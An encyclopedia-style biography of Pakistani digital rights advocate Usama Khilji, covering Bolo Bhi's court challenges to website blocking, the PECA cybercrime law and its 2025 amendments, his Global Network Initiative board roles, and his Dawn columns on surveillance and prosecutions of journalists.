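# Usama Khilji: Pakistani digital rights advocate and director of Bolo Bhi

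## Education, entry into digital rights work and role at Bolo Bhi

Usama Khilji is a Pakistani campaigner for digital rights, meaning human rights such as free expression, privacy and access to information as they apply online. He directs Bolo Bhi, a research and advocacy group that dates from 2012 and whose name is Urdu for "speak up". He is known mostly for his part in Pakistan's long dispute over who may block what on the internet. Bolo Bhi took the government's website-blocking committee to court in 2014, and Khilji has raised related objections before parliamentary committees and in a column for Dawn, an English-language daily. He has since written about artificial intelligence in the column as well. *Stories by Usama Khilji*, Dawn's list of his articles, includes one on AI in warfare from April 2026. He became vice chair of the Global Network Initiative, a membership body concerned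 with free expression and privacy, in October 2024, according to GNI (2024).

### Education and teaching

Khilji earned an MSc in Comparative Politics at the London School of Economics on a Chevening scholarship, a British government award for international students. He teaches mass communication as an adjunct at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad. Both facts come from *Digital Democracy Network Members*, a page of biographies published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The page gives no dates for the degree or the teaching post.

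According to Carnegie, he also regularly trains judges on cybercrime and internet regulation, and teaches digital security to journalists and human rights defenders. Bolo Bhi (2021) adds that he has addressed judges at the Punjab Judicial Academy on the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA), Pakistan's cybercrime law. He has also urged the information technology and human rights committees of both houses of Parliament to review the law.

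The biographies of Khilji from Carnegie, Bolo Bhi and GNI omit his first degree and how he came to digital rights work. The closest thing to a starting date is in an undated note at Tech Policy Press, an online publication, which credits him with over 15 years of campaigning for free speech, privacy and access to information. Even if the note was written in late 2026, it would put his start no later than 2011, before Bolo Bhi existed. It includes no details of what he was doing then or who he worked with.

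### The Facebook and YouTube bans

Pakistan blocked all of Facebook on 19 May 2010 in a dispute over blasphemy. The Lahore High Court lifted the ban on 31 May, after the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the regulator that orders internet providers to block content, assured the court that the offending material was no longer available. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, records these events in its entry *Zulfiqar Ali v. Pakistan*.

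The dispute over Facebook helped bring about Bolo Bhi. Farieha Aziz, then a journalist at the magazine Newsline, attended a press conference at the Karachi Press Club while working on a cover story. A group of citizens there explained how Facebook worked and why blocking an entire platform was a bad idea. Reporters called them blasphemers, a mob manhandled them, and Aziz had to find her own way out. In its introduction to an interview with her, Newsline (2016) presents the incident as the turning point that led her to the subject.

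At that time, outsiders could hardly find out how Pakistan blocked websites. Bolo Bhi worked out the procedure by meeting officials and companies, and Aziz described it in the interview. In 2006 the government had created an Inter-Ministerial Committee for the Evaluation of Websites, with members from several ministries and a nominee of the Inter-Services Intelligence, the country's main spy agency. The committee decided which sites to block and instructed the PTA, which then directed internet providers to block them. According to *NCHR Report on PECA and the 2025 Amendments Act* (Azeem, 2026), a study for Pakistan's statutory human rights commission, the committee had no legal backing, and its targets spread from blasphemy and pornography to political speech.

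In September 2012 the government blocked YouTube because of one video, *Innocence of Muslims*. Azeem attributes the nationwide ban to the lack of a legal framework for asking platforms to remove content. Google had placed warning screens in front of the video, which was enough for Bangladesh and Afghanistan to lift their bans. Pakistan's government insisted on a local version of the site, which would give it some control over content. Google eventually launched one, and within days the PTA told providers to restore access. The interview dates the launch to January 2015, but the correct year is probably 2016, because Access Now, an international digital rights group, dates the ban from 2012 to 2016, and Aziz herself recalled the minister for information technology still explaining it away on television in 2015.

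### The first campaigns

Aziz says "a bunch of us" began to think seriously about forming an organisation in late 2011. They put up a website in January 2012 and managed to register Bolo Bhi that October. Aziz left her jobs at Newsline and a school to work on it full time.

Bolo Bhi first campaigned against a national internet filter. Early in 2012 the government invited companies to bid for a system to filter web addresses across the country, on the Chinese model. Bolo Bhi asked companies around the world not to bid, and some committed not to, Aziz told the free expression group Index on Censorship (*#IndexAwards2016*, 2016). Politicians and civil servants kept telling Bolo Bhi that the PTA was responsible for the filter and they were not, so Aziz's colleague Sana Saleem, also a journalist, and five other citizens petitioned the Sindh High Court. The court ordered the PTA to block sites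 only as its governing statute allowed, which meant acting transparently, notifying the people affected and giving them a chance to be heard.

The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Pakistani court says website blocking violates constitution* predicted that the order would almost certainly end any plan for a million-site blacklist. This proved too hopeful, as the government had blocked YouTube by September, and by 2016 Aziz was complaining about a PTA directive covering more than 400,000 web addresses. Saleem had been more cautious on the day, admitting that the PTA might still find a constitutional way to block sites.

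Aziz also did most of the visible work on the YouTube ban. Another digital rights group, Bytes for All, had brought the case in Lahore, and the High Court appointed her as amicus curiae, a non-party adviser to the court. She tried to shift the focus of the hearings from the video to what people used the platform for. *Students, others suffering from YouTube ban* (Tanveer, 2013) reported her figure that videos from just six educational institutions in Pakistan had drawn about 13 million views on YouTube. Khilji does not appear in these accounts of either campaign.

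### The case against the blocking committee

The clearest early contribution credited to Khilji came in 2013. Bolo Bhi's 2021 letter states that he led a right to information campaign that "uncovered" the inter-ministerial committee, which the group then challenged in court. Aziz attributes the discovery to many conversations with officials and companies, and mentions no such campaign. Both accounts could be true, since the group could have requested information formally while also holding meetings. But the credit to Khilji rests on a biography that his own organisation wrote and attached to a letter he signed.

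In September 2014 the lawyer Babar Sattar said that no law or rules allowed the PTA or the ministry to regulate internet content. He was speaking for *Bring back my YouTube* (2014), a Dawn feature that drew on Bolo Bhi's work. Three months later Aziz took the same argument to the Islamabad High Court in a petition on Bolo Bhi's behalf. The group contended that the committee was an executive body that had given itself its powers. The committee kept no public record of its members, meetings or directives, and it had begun to send orders through the PTA to Facebook and Twitter as well as internet providers. The petition cited Facebook's figure of 1,773 items restricted at the government's request, some of them for criticism of the state, which no Pakistani law forbade.

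On 15 December 2014 Justice Athar Minallah barred the committee from ordering any block without the court's approval, as Dawn's *Inter-ministerial body restrained from blocking websites* (2014) reported. A government official told the court that terrorist material online was too dangerous to leave alone while the case ran. The judge relaxed this restriction in an interim order of 20 January 2015, which, according to CYRILLA's summary, let only the PTA block sites in response to complaints, provided it kept strictly to the law. In March the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, disbanded the committee. Aziz says this was because the government could not show the court any legal basis for the committee.

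Azeem describes the outcome as a landmark ruling that halted arbitrary censorship, but cites Bolo Bhi's own policy brief for this and thanks the group as a partner in the study. CYRILLA's summary also covers the final judgment of 2018, which was much less favourable. By then PECA was in force, and its section 37 gave the PTA the power that the petition had said it lacked. The court therefore held that the PTA could lawfully block websites, provided that it decided for itself, without direction from the federal government, and did not act "arbitrarily and capriciously".

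Bolo Bhi got rid of the committee but lost on the larger question because Parliament had changed the law in the meantime. Aziz had anticipated this in 2016, when she described the official attitude as "if we don't already have the powers, we'll just write them into law". The same court later set firmer limits on the PTA in a case that the Awami Workers Party brought over the blocking of its website. Minallah, by then chief justice, held that the PTA could not use section 37 without due process, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA not empowered to block any website*.

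### The cybercrime bill

PECA defines online crimes and allows the state to block content. Its offences range from unauthorised access to information, punishable by up to three months in prison, to cyberterrorism, punishable by up to 14 years. Section 20 made online defamation a crime. Section 37 let the PTA remove or block content on broad grounds such as national security and public morality, until amendments in 2025 created a separate social media regulator. IPRI (2025), a Pakistani policy institute, dates PECA's enactment to 19 August 2016.

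Bolo Bhi had fought the bill for more than a year by then. The group obtained a leaked draft, published it and began building an alliance against the bill with industry associations and other rights organisations. It held press conferences, ran consultations with lawyers and technologists, and kept a public timeline of every version. Aziz made submissions to the technology committees of both houses in 2015. She objected to a clause that copied the exceptions to free speech from Article 19 of the constitution and left the PTA to interpret them. She also objected to a clause that threatened three years in prison for transmitting anything false or likely to harm a person's reputation, which she feared would silence people who used social media to expose wrongdoing.

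The campaigners had expected the bill to pass within a month, but they delayed it for about a year. Index on Censorship gave Bolo Bhi its campaigning award for the effort in April 2016, the same month the National Assembly passed the bill.

The law's supporters also had a case, since its stated aims included curbing hate speech, terrorist content and the harassment of women. Azeem accepts that it contains real provisions against the abuse of women and children, but objects that its vague definitions let officials apply it much more broadly, and that people have used it against women who spoke publicly about harassment. Khilji made a similar argument in a January 2021 Dawn column, which urged Parliament to delete section 37 because other sections already provided for the removal of content that harms citizens, such as child pornography and cyberstalking. He also objected to section 20 because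 powerful people and sexual predators used it against their accusers.

### The 2021 letter on consultation

On 12 February 2021, less than two weeks after that column, Khilji and Aziz jointly signed Bolo Bhi's letter to the Attorney General. The letter is the best evidence that the two worked as equals. It concerned rules under section 37 that made social media companies answerable for their users' posts and threatened them with nationwide bans for refusing to comply. The first version appeared online in February 2020 without an official announcement. After an outcry, the prime minister said he had suspended it, and in October the government issued a revised version. Several people then challenged the rules in the Islamabad High Court, where the Attorney General promised to consult "relevant stakeholders".

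The promised consultation was a single meeting with 19 named invitees, a week before the next hearing. Khilji and Aziz wrote that they had learned of it only from some of the invitees. The list included the Asia Internet Coalition, which represents large technology companies, but left out Pakistan's own associations of internet providers and software houses, as well as local digital rights groups. Khilji and Aziz asked the cabinet to withdraw the rules before any talks, and wanted a review of section 37 and how the PTA had used it.

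Bolo Bhi had turned down an earlier invitation, and an official could fairly object to that. Dawn's *Online censorship* (2020) recounts that civil society groups boycotted a consultation the PTA held on 4 June 2020. Bolo Bhi said that the invitation had arrived the evening before, and that discussing rules still formally in force would only legitimize them. The Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group, shared some of this distrust, telling the prime minister in December 2020 that the consultation promised in February had never taken place. The letter did not get the rules withdrawn permanently. According to Azeem, the government later relied on them to justify blocking X, formerly Twitter.

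### Whether Khilji co-founded the group

Carnegie and Tech Policy Press both call Khilji a co-founder of Bolo Bhi. In March 2016, four years after it began, Index on Censorship named two founders, Saleem and Aziz, and described a non-profit run by an "all-female team". By that description, Khilji, who is a man, was not among the people running it at the time.

Other evidence from 2016 suggests that Index's list of founders was too short. Index on Censorship published a speech about the award in which Bolo Bhi's representative said that "my colleagues and I" had founded the group, which means there were at least three founders. Bolo Bhi's 2021 letter, the most carefully worded source, calls Aziz a "co-founder" and Khilji a "founding member", and says Khilji was director from 2017. Aziz and Saleem had both held that title before him. Aziz used it in court in 2013 and still held it in May 2016,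 and the Open Society Foundations introduced Saleem as director in *Keeping the Internet Open for All in Pakistan*, Saleem's video about the cybercrime law.

Dawn makes a similar distinction, calling Aziz "a co-founder" in 2020 and Khilji "director" from 2021 to 2026. GNI and the organisers of APrIGF (2024), a regional internet governance forum, also call him just director. "Founding member, and director since 2017" is therefore the safest description, though it is the group's own and dates from nine years after the event. This description would fit Index's profile if Khilji had belonged to Bolo Bhi in its early years without helping to run it, but none of these sources confirms that. Aziz did not leave when he took over. She signed as co-founder in Aziz and Krishnamurthy's *TLPC and Bolo Bhi Explore Global Perspectives on Content Regulation*, which covers joint research with an American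 law clinic and discusses events of 2024.

The group's home city is also uncertain. Bolo Bhi's *About Us* page doesn't list one, and GNI describes the organisation only as "Pakistan-based". Aziz lives in Karachi, according to the 2021 letter, and Khilji's university post is in Islamabad.

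## Work in international coalitions and forums

Khilji has done most of his international work through the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where he has held posts since 2019. While Bolo Bhi challenged the officials in Pakistan who order websites blocked, GNI works with the companies that receive such orders and tries to get them to respond in ways that protect their users.

### GNI's members and principles

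GNI's members are technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, but not governments. It began in 2008 with 22 members and now has more than 100, according to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025), a post by the manager of its company assessments. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* lists 15 companies for the round that began in 2024, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Telenor and Zoom, but not Amazon or X.

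The commitments companies make in *The GNI Principles* cover only free expression and privacy. They mainly concern how a company should respond when a government tells it to remove content, restrict communications or hand over user data. Under these commitments, companies should obey the law wherever they operate, but where a law falls short of international human rights standards, they should also limit the harm it does and respect users' rights as far as they can.

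GNI's *Implementation Guidelines* explain what a company should do when these two duties conflict. It should insist that the government follow its own legal procedures, and it should ask for a written order that gives the legal basis and names the responsible official. It should interpret the order narrowly and tell users what it has blocked and on whose authority. If an order looks unlawful or too broad, the company can ask officials to change it or challenge it in court, though the guidelines acknowledge that no company can challenge every order. A company that followed these steps would have had good grounds to question orders from Pakistan's inter-ministerial committee, which had no legal backing.

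The guidelines also require human rights due diligence, in which a company continually assesses its actual and potential effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds to prevent harm, tracks the results and reports on them. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the guidelines, companies should look more closely before entering a country with weak protections, buying another company or launching a new technology. They should also consult human rights groups and people in the country concerned, which gives organisations like Bolo Bhi a way to be heard.

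### How the assessments work

A new member company assesses itself after one year and presents the results to GNI's board. After that, an outside assessor examines the company every two to three years. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the procedure. The company picks a GNI-accredited assessor and negotiates the fee with it. The assessor must be independent of the company, and its team may not take a job there for 12 months afterwards.

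The assessor first reviews the company's policies, such as who is responsible for human rights and how staff pass difficult requests up to senior managers. The assessor then uses case studies, usually eight, to test whether the company followed these policies. GNI suggests that four cover government demands, split between free expression and privacy, and that at least two cover due diligence. Members from outside the companies propose cases. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor must list any proposals they rejected and explain why.

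The company may write the first draft of most of the report, in which case the assessor checks the draft and remains responsible for its contents. The company then gets two opportunities to correct errors and remove confidential material. A task force of GNI members reads the result, questions the company and the assessor at a meeting, and reaches an initial view. Finally, the board decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to implement the principles and is improving over time. GNI's *Board of Directors* page lists 12 seats for companies and 13 for the other three groups combined, plus an independent chair and a vice chair.

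GNI has no power over a company beyond the terms of its membership. If the assessor finds a problem, the company must draw up a plan and timetable for correcting it. If the company still falls short, the board can place it under special review for 120 days, extend the review, and eventually expel it. The toolkit's sanctions do not include fines, orders to restore content or compensation for users. The assessor cannot force a company to hand over documents. A company may withhold information to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, its contracts or its competitive position, but the assessor must report any case where this seriously affected the assessment.

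### Khilji's posts at GNI

According to GNI's notice of his appointment as vice chair, Khilji served as an alternate board member and co-chaired the Membership Committee between 2019 and 2024. GNI's *Board of Directors (2017 – 2020)* page lists him as a civil society alternate representing Bolo Bhi. The notice gives no example of a decision he influenced in either post.

In October 2024 he succeeded Agustina Del Campo, who directs a research centre on free expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, as vice chair of GNI's board. The vice chair must come from one of the non-company groups, according to *GNI Seeks New Independent Chair for Board of Directors*, and works alongside the independent chair, Vicky Bowman. Bowman welcomed Khilji's experience of campaigning in South Asia. GNI has reason to want it, since *GNI Annual Report 2024* points to "ongoing gaps in evidence and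 expertise from the Global Majority", a term for Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Khilji is very probably still vice chair of GNI's board in late 2026. GNI's board page listed him in that role in March 2026, and the title of *GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!* (2024) indicates that the current board's term runs to 2027. GNI's *News & Media Releases* page announced no successor between late August and early November 2026. It is unclear whether he has his own vote, because the board page counts the vice chair as part of the board but lists him among the alternate members.

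### The argument for regulating jointly

When he was appointed, Khilji said GNI had shown that "co-regulation in the industry with a multistakeholder approach is possible" (an approach in which governments, companies, civil society and experts all take part). He noted that states, starting with the EU, were making human rights due diligence compulsory, and argued that GNI's experience could help shape practice under the new rules.

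Co-regulation usually means that the state sets a framework and industry helps carry it out. GNI has no government members, so it is closer to self-regulation with outsiders taking part. Its history still gives Khilji's claim some support, because companies have let campaigners, academics and investors examine sensitive cases over several rounds of assessment. The number of companies due for assessment has grown from three in the first round to 15 in the latest.

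There is less evidence that GNI has influenced compulsory rules. Most of the documented influence is that of law on GNI. The toolkit draws on an EU directive about corporate reporting and lets assessors consider legal compliance that an independent party has already checked. Aung adds that GNI staggered its latest round partly to fit regulatory deadlines. GNI also hopes its assessments will help companies prepare for new laws, which is closer to what Khilji had in mind, but Aung gives no example of a regulator adopting GNI's methods.

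Khilji also welcomed a change that opened the assessments to GNI's whole membership. Previously, only the board reviewed the reports. Now any member who meets the training, participation and confidentiality requirements can join the committee that supplies the task forces, although the board still has the final say. He expected wider participation to make the process more robust. The change should at least bring in people who know more of the countries involved, but it does not give the public more information.

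### The objection to voluntary schemes

The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that companies control much of their own review. At GNI, they choose and pay the assessor, can draft most of the report, and can keep non-public information out of what GNI publishes. Companies also have no legal duty to join.

The published results do little to settle whether this matters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments* reports that the board found all five companies compliant in that round. "Compliant" meant that they were making good faith efforts and trying to improve, which is a much weaker finding than that they had handled government demands well. In the 2021/22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases at 11 companies, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022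 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That is an average of eight cases per company, while a large company can receive thousands of government requests a year. The public reports also combine the cases and remove many identifying details, so a Pakistani user often could not tell from them how a company had treated an order from the PTA.

Access Now praised Meta and Microsoft for engaging with its questions about human rights and criticised Google and Amazon for staying silent. Google is a founding member of GNI and has been assessed since the first round, but it still did not answer, and GNI had no means of making it do so. GNI's principles do not oblige a company to reply to every campaign group, so this is evidence of the limits of voluntary engagement in general. Microsoft's behaviour counts in favour of engagement, because it published findings about the use of its products in Gaza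 and acted on them, which Access Now called a first in the sector. Khilji has himself criticised technology companies' military contracts in his column.

GNI defends the secrecy in the FAQ, saying that confidentiality lets companies share information and lets the board discuss sensitive government requests in detail. On its *Assessment Reports* page, it adds that anonymous cases preserve companies' ability to resist excessive demands. This is a reasonable defence, because a government that learned how a company had resisted its orders could retaliate against the company or its local staff. GNI also acknowledges that its board cannot check whether a company acted properly on every request.

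The defence is weaker on compulsion, because confidentiality may produce franker discussions among members but cannot bring in a company that stays outside GNI or compensate someone whose post a company wrongly removed. Compulsory due diligence could reach companies that stay outside, and could help users whose posts were wrongly removed if the law gave them a right to a remedy. Khilji's argument is therefore strongest if GNI's methods supplement enforceable rules. His statement fits that reading, but does not cover what a regulator should do when a company's private assessment and its public conduct disagree.

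### Other memberships

Khilji belongs to the Carnegie Endowment's Digital Democracy Network, whose 13 listed members study or campaign on the politics of technology in countries including Argentina, Brazil, Nigeria, Uganda and Turkey. Its membership overlaps with GNI's and includes Del Campo and Lillian Nalwoga, a Ugandan researcher on GNI's board. Carnegie does not give the year Khilji joined, but GNI listed his membership in the network as current in October 2024.

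In 2021 he sat on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Systemic Inequality and Social Cohesion, an expert group. A conference profile from August 2024 still described this role in the present tense, but GNI used the past tense two months later, so the profile was probably out of date.

Carnegie's undated biography also lists him as a member of Facebook's privacy experts group for Asia Pacific. It does not explain what the group does or whether the company pays its members. It lists both this role and his GNI board role as current, and the GNI board judges the assessment of Meta, Facebook's owner. But GNI allows board members to have company ties, and Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights policy, is also on the board.

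In October 2024, GNI also listed Khilji as having a current role in a Global South working group on investor engagement at the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Investors can press a company over its human rights record without waiting for a law, and GNI has investor members for similar reasons.

### Conference appearances

According to Carnegie, Khilji regularly speaks at events including the UN's Internet Governance Forum and RightsCon, a large digital rights conference, but it gives no dates or topics. The Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum, held in Taipei on 21–23 August 2024, also published a profile of him, which lists his positions but not what he spoke about.

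Khilji spoke at GNI's Annual Learning Forum in Buenos Aires on 22 October 2025, on a panel about intermediary liability, or when the law should hold platforms responsible for what their users post. He said that governments in South Asia were increasingly trying to impose criminal penalties on platforms and journalists "under the guise of combating misinformation", in the words of Rashid (2025) in *Event Summary*, GNI's account of the day. He also pointed to popular movements from Sri Lanka to Nepal that had resisted repression and demanded reform.

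His description matches Bolo Bhi's experience with the 2020 rules, which threatened platforms with nationwide bans. But he gave it to a friendly panel. The other speakers came from Google, Yahoo and a Brazilian privacy group, with Del Campo as moderator, so no official was there to argue that false information does enough harm to justify penalties. Rafael Zanatta, the Brazilian speaker, came closest to that position. He wanted platforms to face real accountability under clear standards, and worried that a recent ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court, which created four liability regimes, could weaken free expression without making platforms more accountable.

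## His Dawn column on censorship and surveillance in Pakistan

Khilji has argued in his Dawn column that Pakistan's government punishes critics in the name of public order. The column goes back at least to October 2017, when *A paranoid state* urged the government to treat criticism from citizens as feedback. He published 14 columns between late August 2020 and early March 2021, about one a fortnight, but only four in 2025. He then wrote one a month from January 2026, and the latest known column appeared on 3 May.

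Most of the columns are about the internet, including censorship, privacy, the conduct of technology companies and, in two columns, artificial intelligence. He has also written about Pashtun rights movements, the status that English confers in Pakistan, and the demolition of working-class homes in Islamabad. The columns sometimes include praise, as in January 2019, when he saw "welcome steps" in a draft data protection law.

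### The monitoring system and the firewall

In July 2019 senators were asking which company had supplied the Web Monitoring System, which the PTA was installing to watch internet traffic across the country. Khilji set out the PTA's case in *Internet surveillance* (2019) before criticising it. The PTA wanted to catch "grey traffic", international calls routed through illegal gateways to avoid taxes and fees. The PTA's other aims included national security, call records and service quality. It said the system was not "intended to curtail freedom of use of internet by legitimate users".

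Khilji welcomed this assurance but pointed out that nothing enforced it. He accepted that the state might need to monitor traffic for national security, provided a court issued a warrant first. He also wanted a data protection law, penalties for misuse and a public explanation of how the system worked.

The reported supplier was Sandvine, a maker of network equipment. In 2012 it was one of five companies that told Bolo Bhi they would not bid for the national web filter. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, cited Citizen Lab's finding that Sandvine's equipment was blocking journalism and human rights content. Someone at a Pakistani firm, Inbox Business Technologies, told the online magazine Coda Story that the system was not yet running. Inbox appeared to have a licence to install the equipment, but the PTA denied having any contract with the firm. The denial may have been literally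 true, because the regulations made telecom companies pay for the system. Officials also cited this arrangement when they told the Senate that no public money was involved. Khilji replied that the public had a right to know because it pays the telecom companies.

Khilji's *Firewall confusion* (2026) describes what Pakistanis call the firewall as an upgrade of this system. He dates the upgrade from 2023 and the firewall from 2024, and cites an Al Jazeera estimate that it cost between $72 million and $107 million. He was responding to press reports that the government was withdrawing the firewall because it had damaged internet service. On 26 February 2026, the top civil servant at the information technology ministry told a National Assembly committee that the firewall was still fully functional. Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, says the government has admitted using deep packet inspection,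 a technique that examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination.

It is harder to show that officials have used the firewall for censorship. Khilji mentions journalists whose YouTube videos lost viewers after the upgrade, and WhatsApp faults during mass protests. Both fit his account, but a change in YouTube's recommendations could also reduce an audience, and crowds can overload a mobile network. Website blocking isn't proof either, since the PTA was ordering internet providers to block sites long before the firewall existed. Khilji cites no technical measurements of the network, which would be better evidence.

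The evidence that the firewall slowed the internet is also incomplete. In a January 2025 letter to the prime minister, GNI said that internet speeds in Pakistan had dropped by more than 30%, a figure that Azeem repeats. Khilji was already GNI's vice chair, so the letter is not fully independent support for him, and the passage Azeem quotes does not blame the firewall. Khilji writes that the state has never diagnosed the slowdown. He also notes that about 1.6 million Pakistanis emigrated in 2024, but offers no evidence of how many left because of the internet. The firewall could well have slowed traffic, since inspecting data takes processing power, but nobody has proved that it did.

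His case on surveillance is stronger. The Dawn editorial *Public insecurity* (2025) describes a second system, which the PTA ordered every telecom operator to install in 2024 and which gives intelligence agencies instant access to call logs, private messages and browsing history. The Islamabad High Court tried to impose safeguards, but a Supreme Court bench suspended its order and, by September 2025, had not heard the case since December 2024. The system was therefore running without the court's safeguards, a situation Khilji had warned about in 2019.

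In 2026 he mostly called for disclosure. He asked the PTA and the ministry to publish their contracts and let Parliament examine the system, and he asked the Islamabad High Court to hear the journalist Hamid Mir's challenge to the firewall. He did not ask for the firewall's removal, and he agreed that firewalls are important against cyberattacks.

### The 2025 amendments to PECA

Khilji first criticised the amendments when they were still a draft, in *Legalising Big Brother* (2024). The draft made spreading false information punishable by up to five years in prison and created a regulator called the Digital Rights Protection Authority. Khilji objected that government appointees cannot decide what is true, especially since much disinformation comes from officials. He agreed that the PTA should lose its powers over content and concentrate on improving internet service, but he did not want another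 censor to take over those powers.

The government reduced the maximum sentence to three years and renamed the regulator. The National Assembly then passed the bill within minutes, after the opposition walked out, as Such TV's *National Assembly passes amendments to PECA law unopposed* reported. Two days later, on 25 January, Khilji complained in *Throttling free speech* (2025) that there had been no consultation. The president signed the bill on 29 January.

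The new offence, section 26-A, covers anyone who intentionally spreads information online that they know, or have "reason to believe", is false or fake, and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the law does not define "fake or false". A prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused knew the information was false, or that any panic followed, although the requirement of intent should protect people who make honest mistakes.

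The amendments also moved the power to order content removed from the PTA to a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) gives its composition and powers:

- It has nine members. Three hold their seats because of their official posts, including the interior secretary, and the federal government appoints the chairperson and the other five.
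- It can order platforms to remove nine kinds of content, including false information, material against the "ideology of Pakistan", and "aspersions" against any person, including judges, members of the armed forces and legislators.
- The chairperson can order a block alone, although the other members must ratify it within 48 hours.
- It can require platforms to enlist with it, and can block all or part of a platform that breaks the law until the platform complies.
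- The government can give it binding directives on policy, and has the final say on what counts as policy.

The last of these powers supports Khilji's claim that the new authority would be "an extension of the government's will". He contrasted the authority with the PTA, which on paper could refuse government directives. But he wrote that the PTA had told courts the interior ministry ordered it to block X. That defence seems inconsistent with the 2018 judgment in Bolo Bhi's own case, which required the PTA to decide for itself. The law does require the new authority to put its orders in writing and publish an annual report, safeguards that the old inter-ministerial committee lacked.

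Two of Khilji's other claims need qualifying. He says the 2025 amendments allowed people who were not victims to file complaints, but Azeem traces that change to a 2023 amendment. The official text of the 2025 amendments supports the earlier date, because it replaces an existing definition of "complainant". It also adds a definition of "person" that includes companies and public bodies, which supports Khilji's argument that the state can now be the complainant. He also warned that the draft would bring virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, under the law's definition of social media. The final definition mainly covers services whose primary purpose is to let users post or share content. Azeem reads it as including VPNs, but that reading is strained.

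### The government's defence

According to Azeem, the information minister told Pakistan's human rights commission that the amendments mainly aimed to fight misinformation and protect vulnerable groups such as women and minorities. He considered the Defamation Ordinance of 2002 too weak to deal with serious offences committed through social media. The government also presented the law as protecting mainstream media and licensed journalists against unregulated voices online, and said it would consult on the detailed rules.

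The harm he described is real. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, has recorded about 20,000 cases through its harassment helpline, and women filed 58% of them. But a new offence of causing public panic does little for these victims, because PECA already covered such abuse and Azeem found that the police often handled complaints badly. In one case, a woman said that private photographs from the phone she had handed over as evidence later appeared in WhatsApp groups linked to the investigators.

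The minister and Khilji also disagree about appeals. Under the new law, a tribunal of a retired high court judge, a journalist and a software engineer hears appeals against the authority, and only the Supreme Court can hear an appeal from the tribunal. Khilji says this bypasses the high courts and denies people a fair trial. The minister answered that the tribunals would speed up cases, and that people could still go to a high court under Article 199 of the constitution. Khilji has the better argument here, because Article 199 lets a high court check whether a public body acted lawfully, which is useful but narrower than a full appeal.

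### Cases against journalists and lawyers

In *Criminalising free speech*, a January 2026 column listing cases from the amended law's first year, Khilji wrote that senators had promised the authorities would not use the law against journalists. The authorities have broken that promise. Global Voices' *Criminalized and silenced* (2025) reports a section 26-A charge against Ahmad Noorani, an investigative journalist in exile, mainly over what he published about a train attack in Balochistan. In 2026 the police used the same section to arrest Fakhar-ur-Rehman, who works for a Turkish news agency. A court later granted him bail.

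The interior minister told the National Assembly that the authorities had registered 187 cases under section 26-A, according to the Digital Rights Foundation. They therefore use the section regularly, but it is unclear from the total how many of the accused were journalists. The problem began before 2025. Dawn's *Imaan-Hadi arrest and a state at war with dissent* cites a journalists' union figure of 150 journalists facing PECA charges in December 2024 alone, before section 26-A existed.

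Khilji's own list is useful but omits the section involved for most of the journalists he names. He dates the arrest of Farhan Mallick, founder of the media platform Raftar, to February 2025, but it was probably in March, because JournalismPakistan's *State as judge* describes Mallick in custody and awaiting a hearing on 25 March.

In the gravest case, an Islamabad court sentenced Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, married human rights lawyers, to 17 years in prison on 24 January 2026. (A Columbia University newsletter on the media law blog Inforrm gives ten years, perhaps because it counts the terms for separate offences differently.) The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency, which the 2025 amendments created, accused Mazari of spreading narratives that "align with hostile terrorist groups" (Dawn, *No dissent*). The judge agreed that the couple's advocacy for people in Balochistan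 and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had promoted the ideas of banned groups (ICPS, *The Death of Dialogue*, 2026). The couple denied all the charges (Index on Censorship, 2026).

Khilji replied in *Monopolising truth* (2026) that the court had confused campaigning against enforced disappearances with support for terrorism. He noted that Mazari wrote all the tweets and that Chattha received the same sentence for reposting them, which thousands of others had also done. He also objected that the judge gave his verdict before cross-examination was complete and while an application to move the case to another judge was pending.

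This case is strong evidence that PECA can put lawyers in prison for what they post, but weaker evidence about the 2025 amendments. The court convicted the couple of spreading false information, but also of cyberterrorism and glorifying an offence, which both date from 2016. If the tweets date from 2021, as Khilji says, the court applied section 26-A to posts made more than three years before the section existed. Global Voices' *Pakistan jails two lawyers for 17 years over old tweets* (2026) dates them between 2021 and 2025, so some may have been posted after the section was added.

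Khilji returned to section 26-A on World Press Freedom Day, in *Stifling the press* (2026). He applied the test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Pakistan has ratified. The test allows a state to restrict speech only if the restriction has a clear basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Khilji said that section 26-A fails all three requirements. His best points are that the law leaves "false information" undefined and that three years in prison is excessive. His complaint that Parliament consulted nobody is fair, but it concerns how the law was made more than whether it meets the test. A narrower offence, limited to deliberate falsehoods that endanger lives, would be easier to defend.

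In the same column he called financial pressure the "most insidious" form of censorship. He wrote that the state withholds its advertising from critical outlets and presses private companies to do the same, and that some media employees had gone unpaid for over three months. He named no outlets or officials, so the claim is difficult to check. He asked the state to begin "confidence-building measures" with the media and the opposition. This was a milder request than in January, when he had wanted Parliament to undo the amendments and decriminalise defamation.

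### What the courts have held

Khilji predicted in January 2025 that any independent court would strike the amendments down. The Islamabad High Court had set a partial precedent in April 2022, when it struck down an ordinance that extended PECA's defamation offence to criticism of the military, the judiciary and other state institutions. That ordinance concerned criminal charges, whereas the 2025 act makes "aspersions" a ground for removing content.

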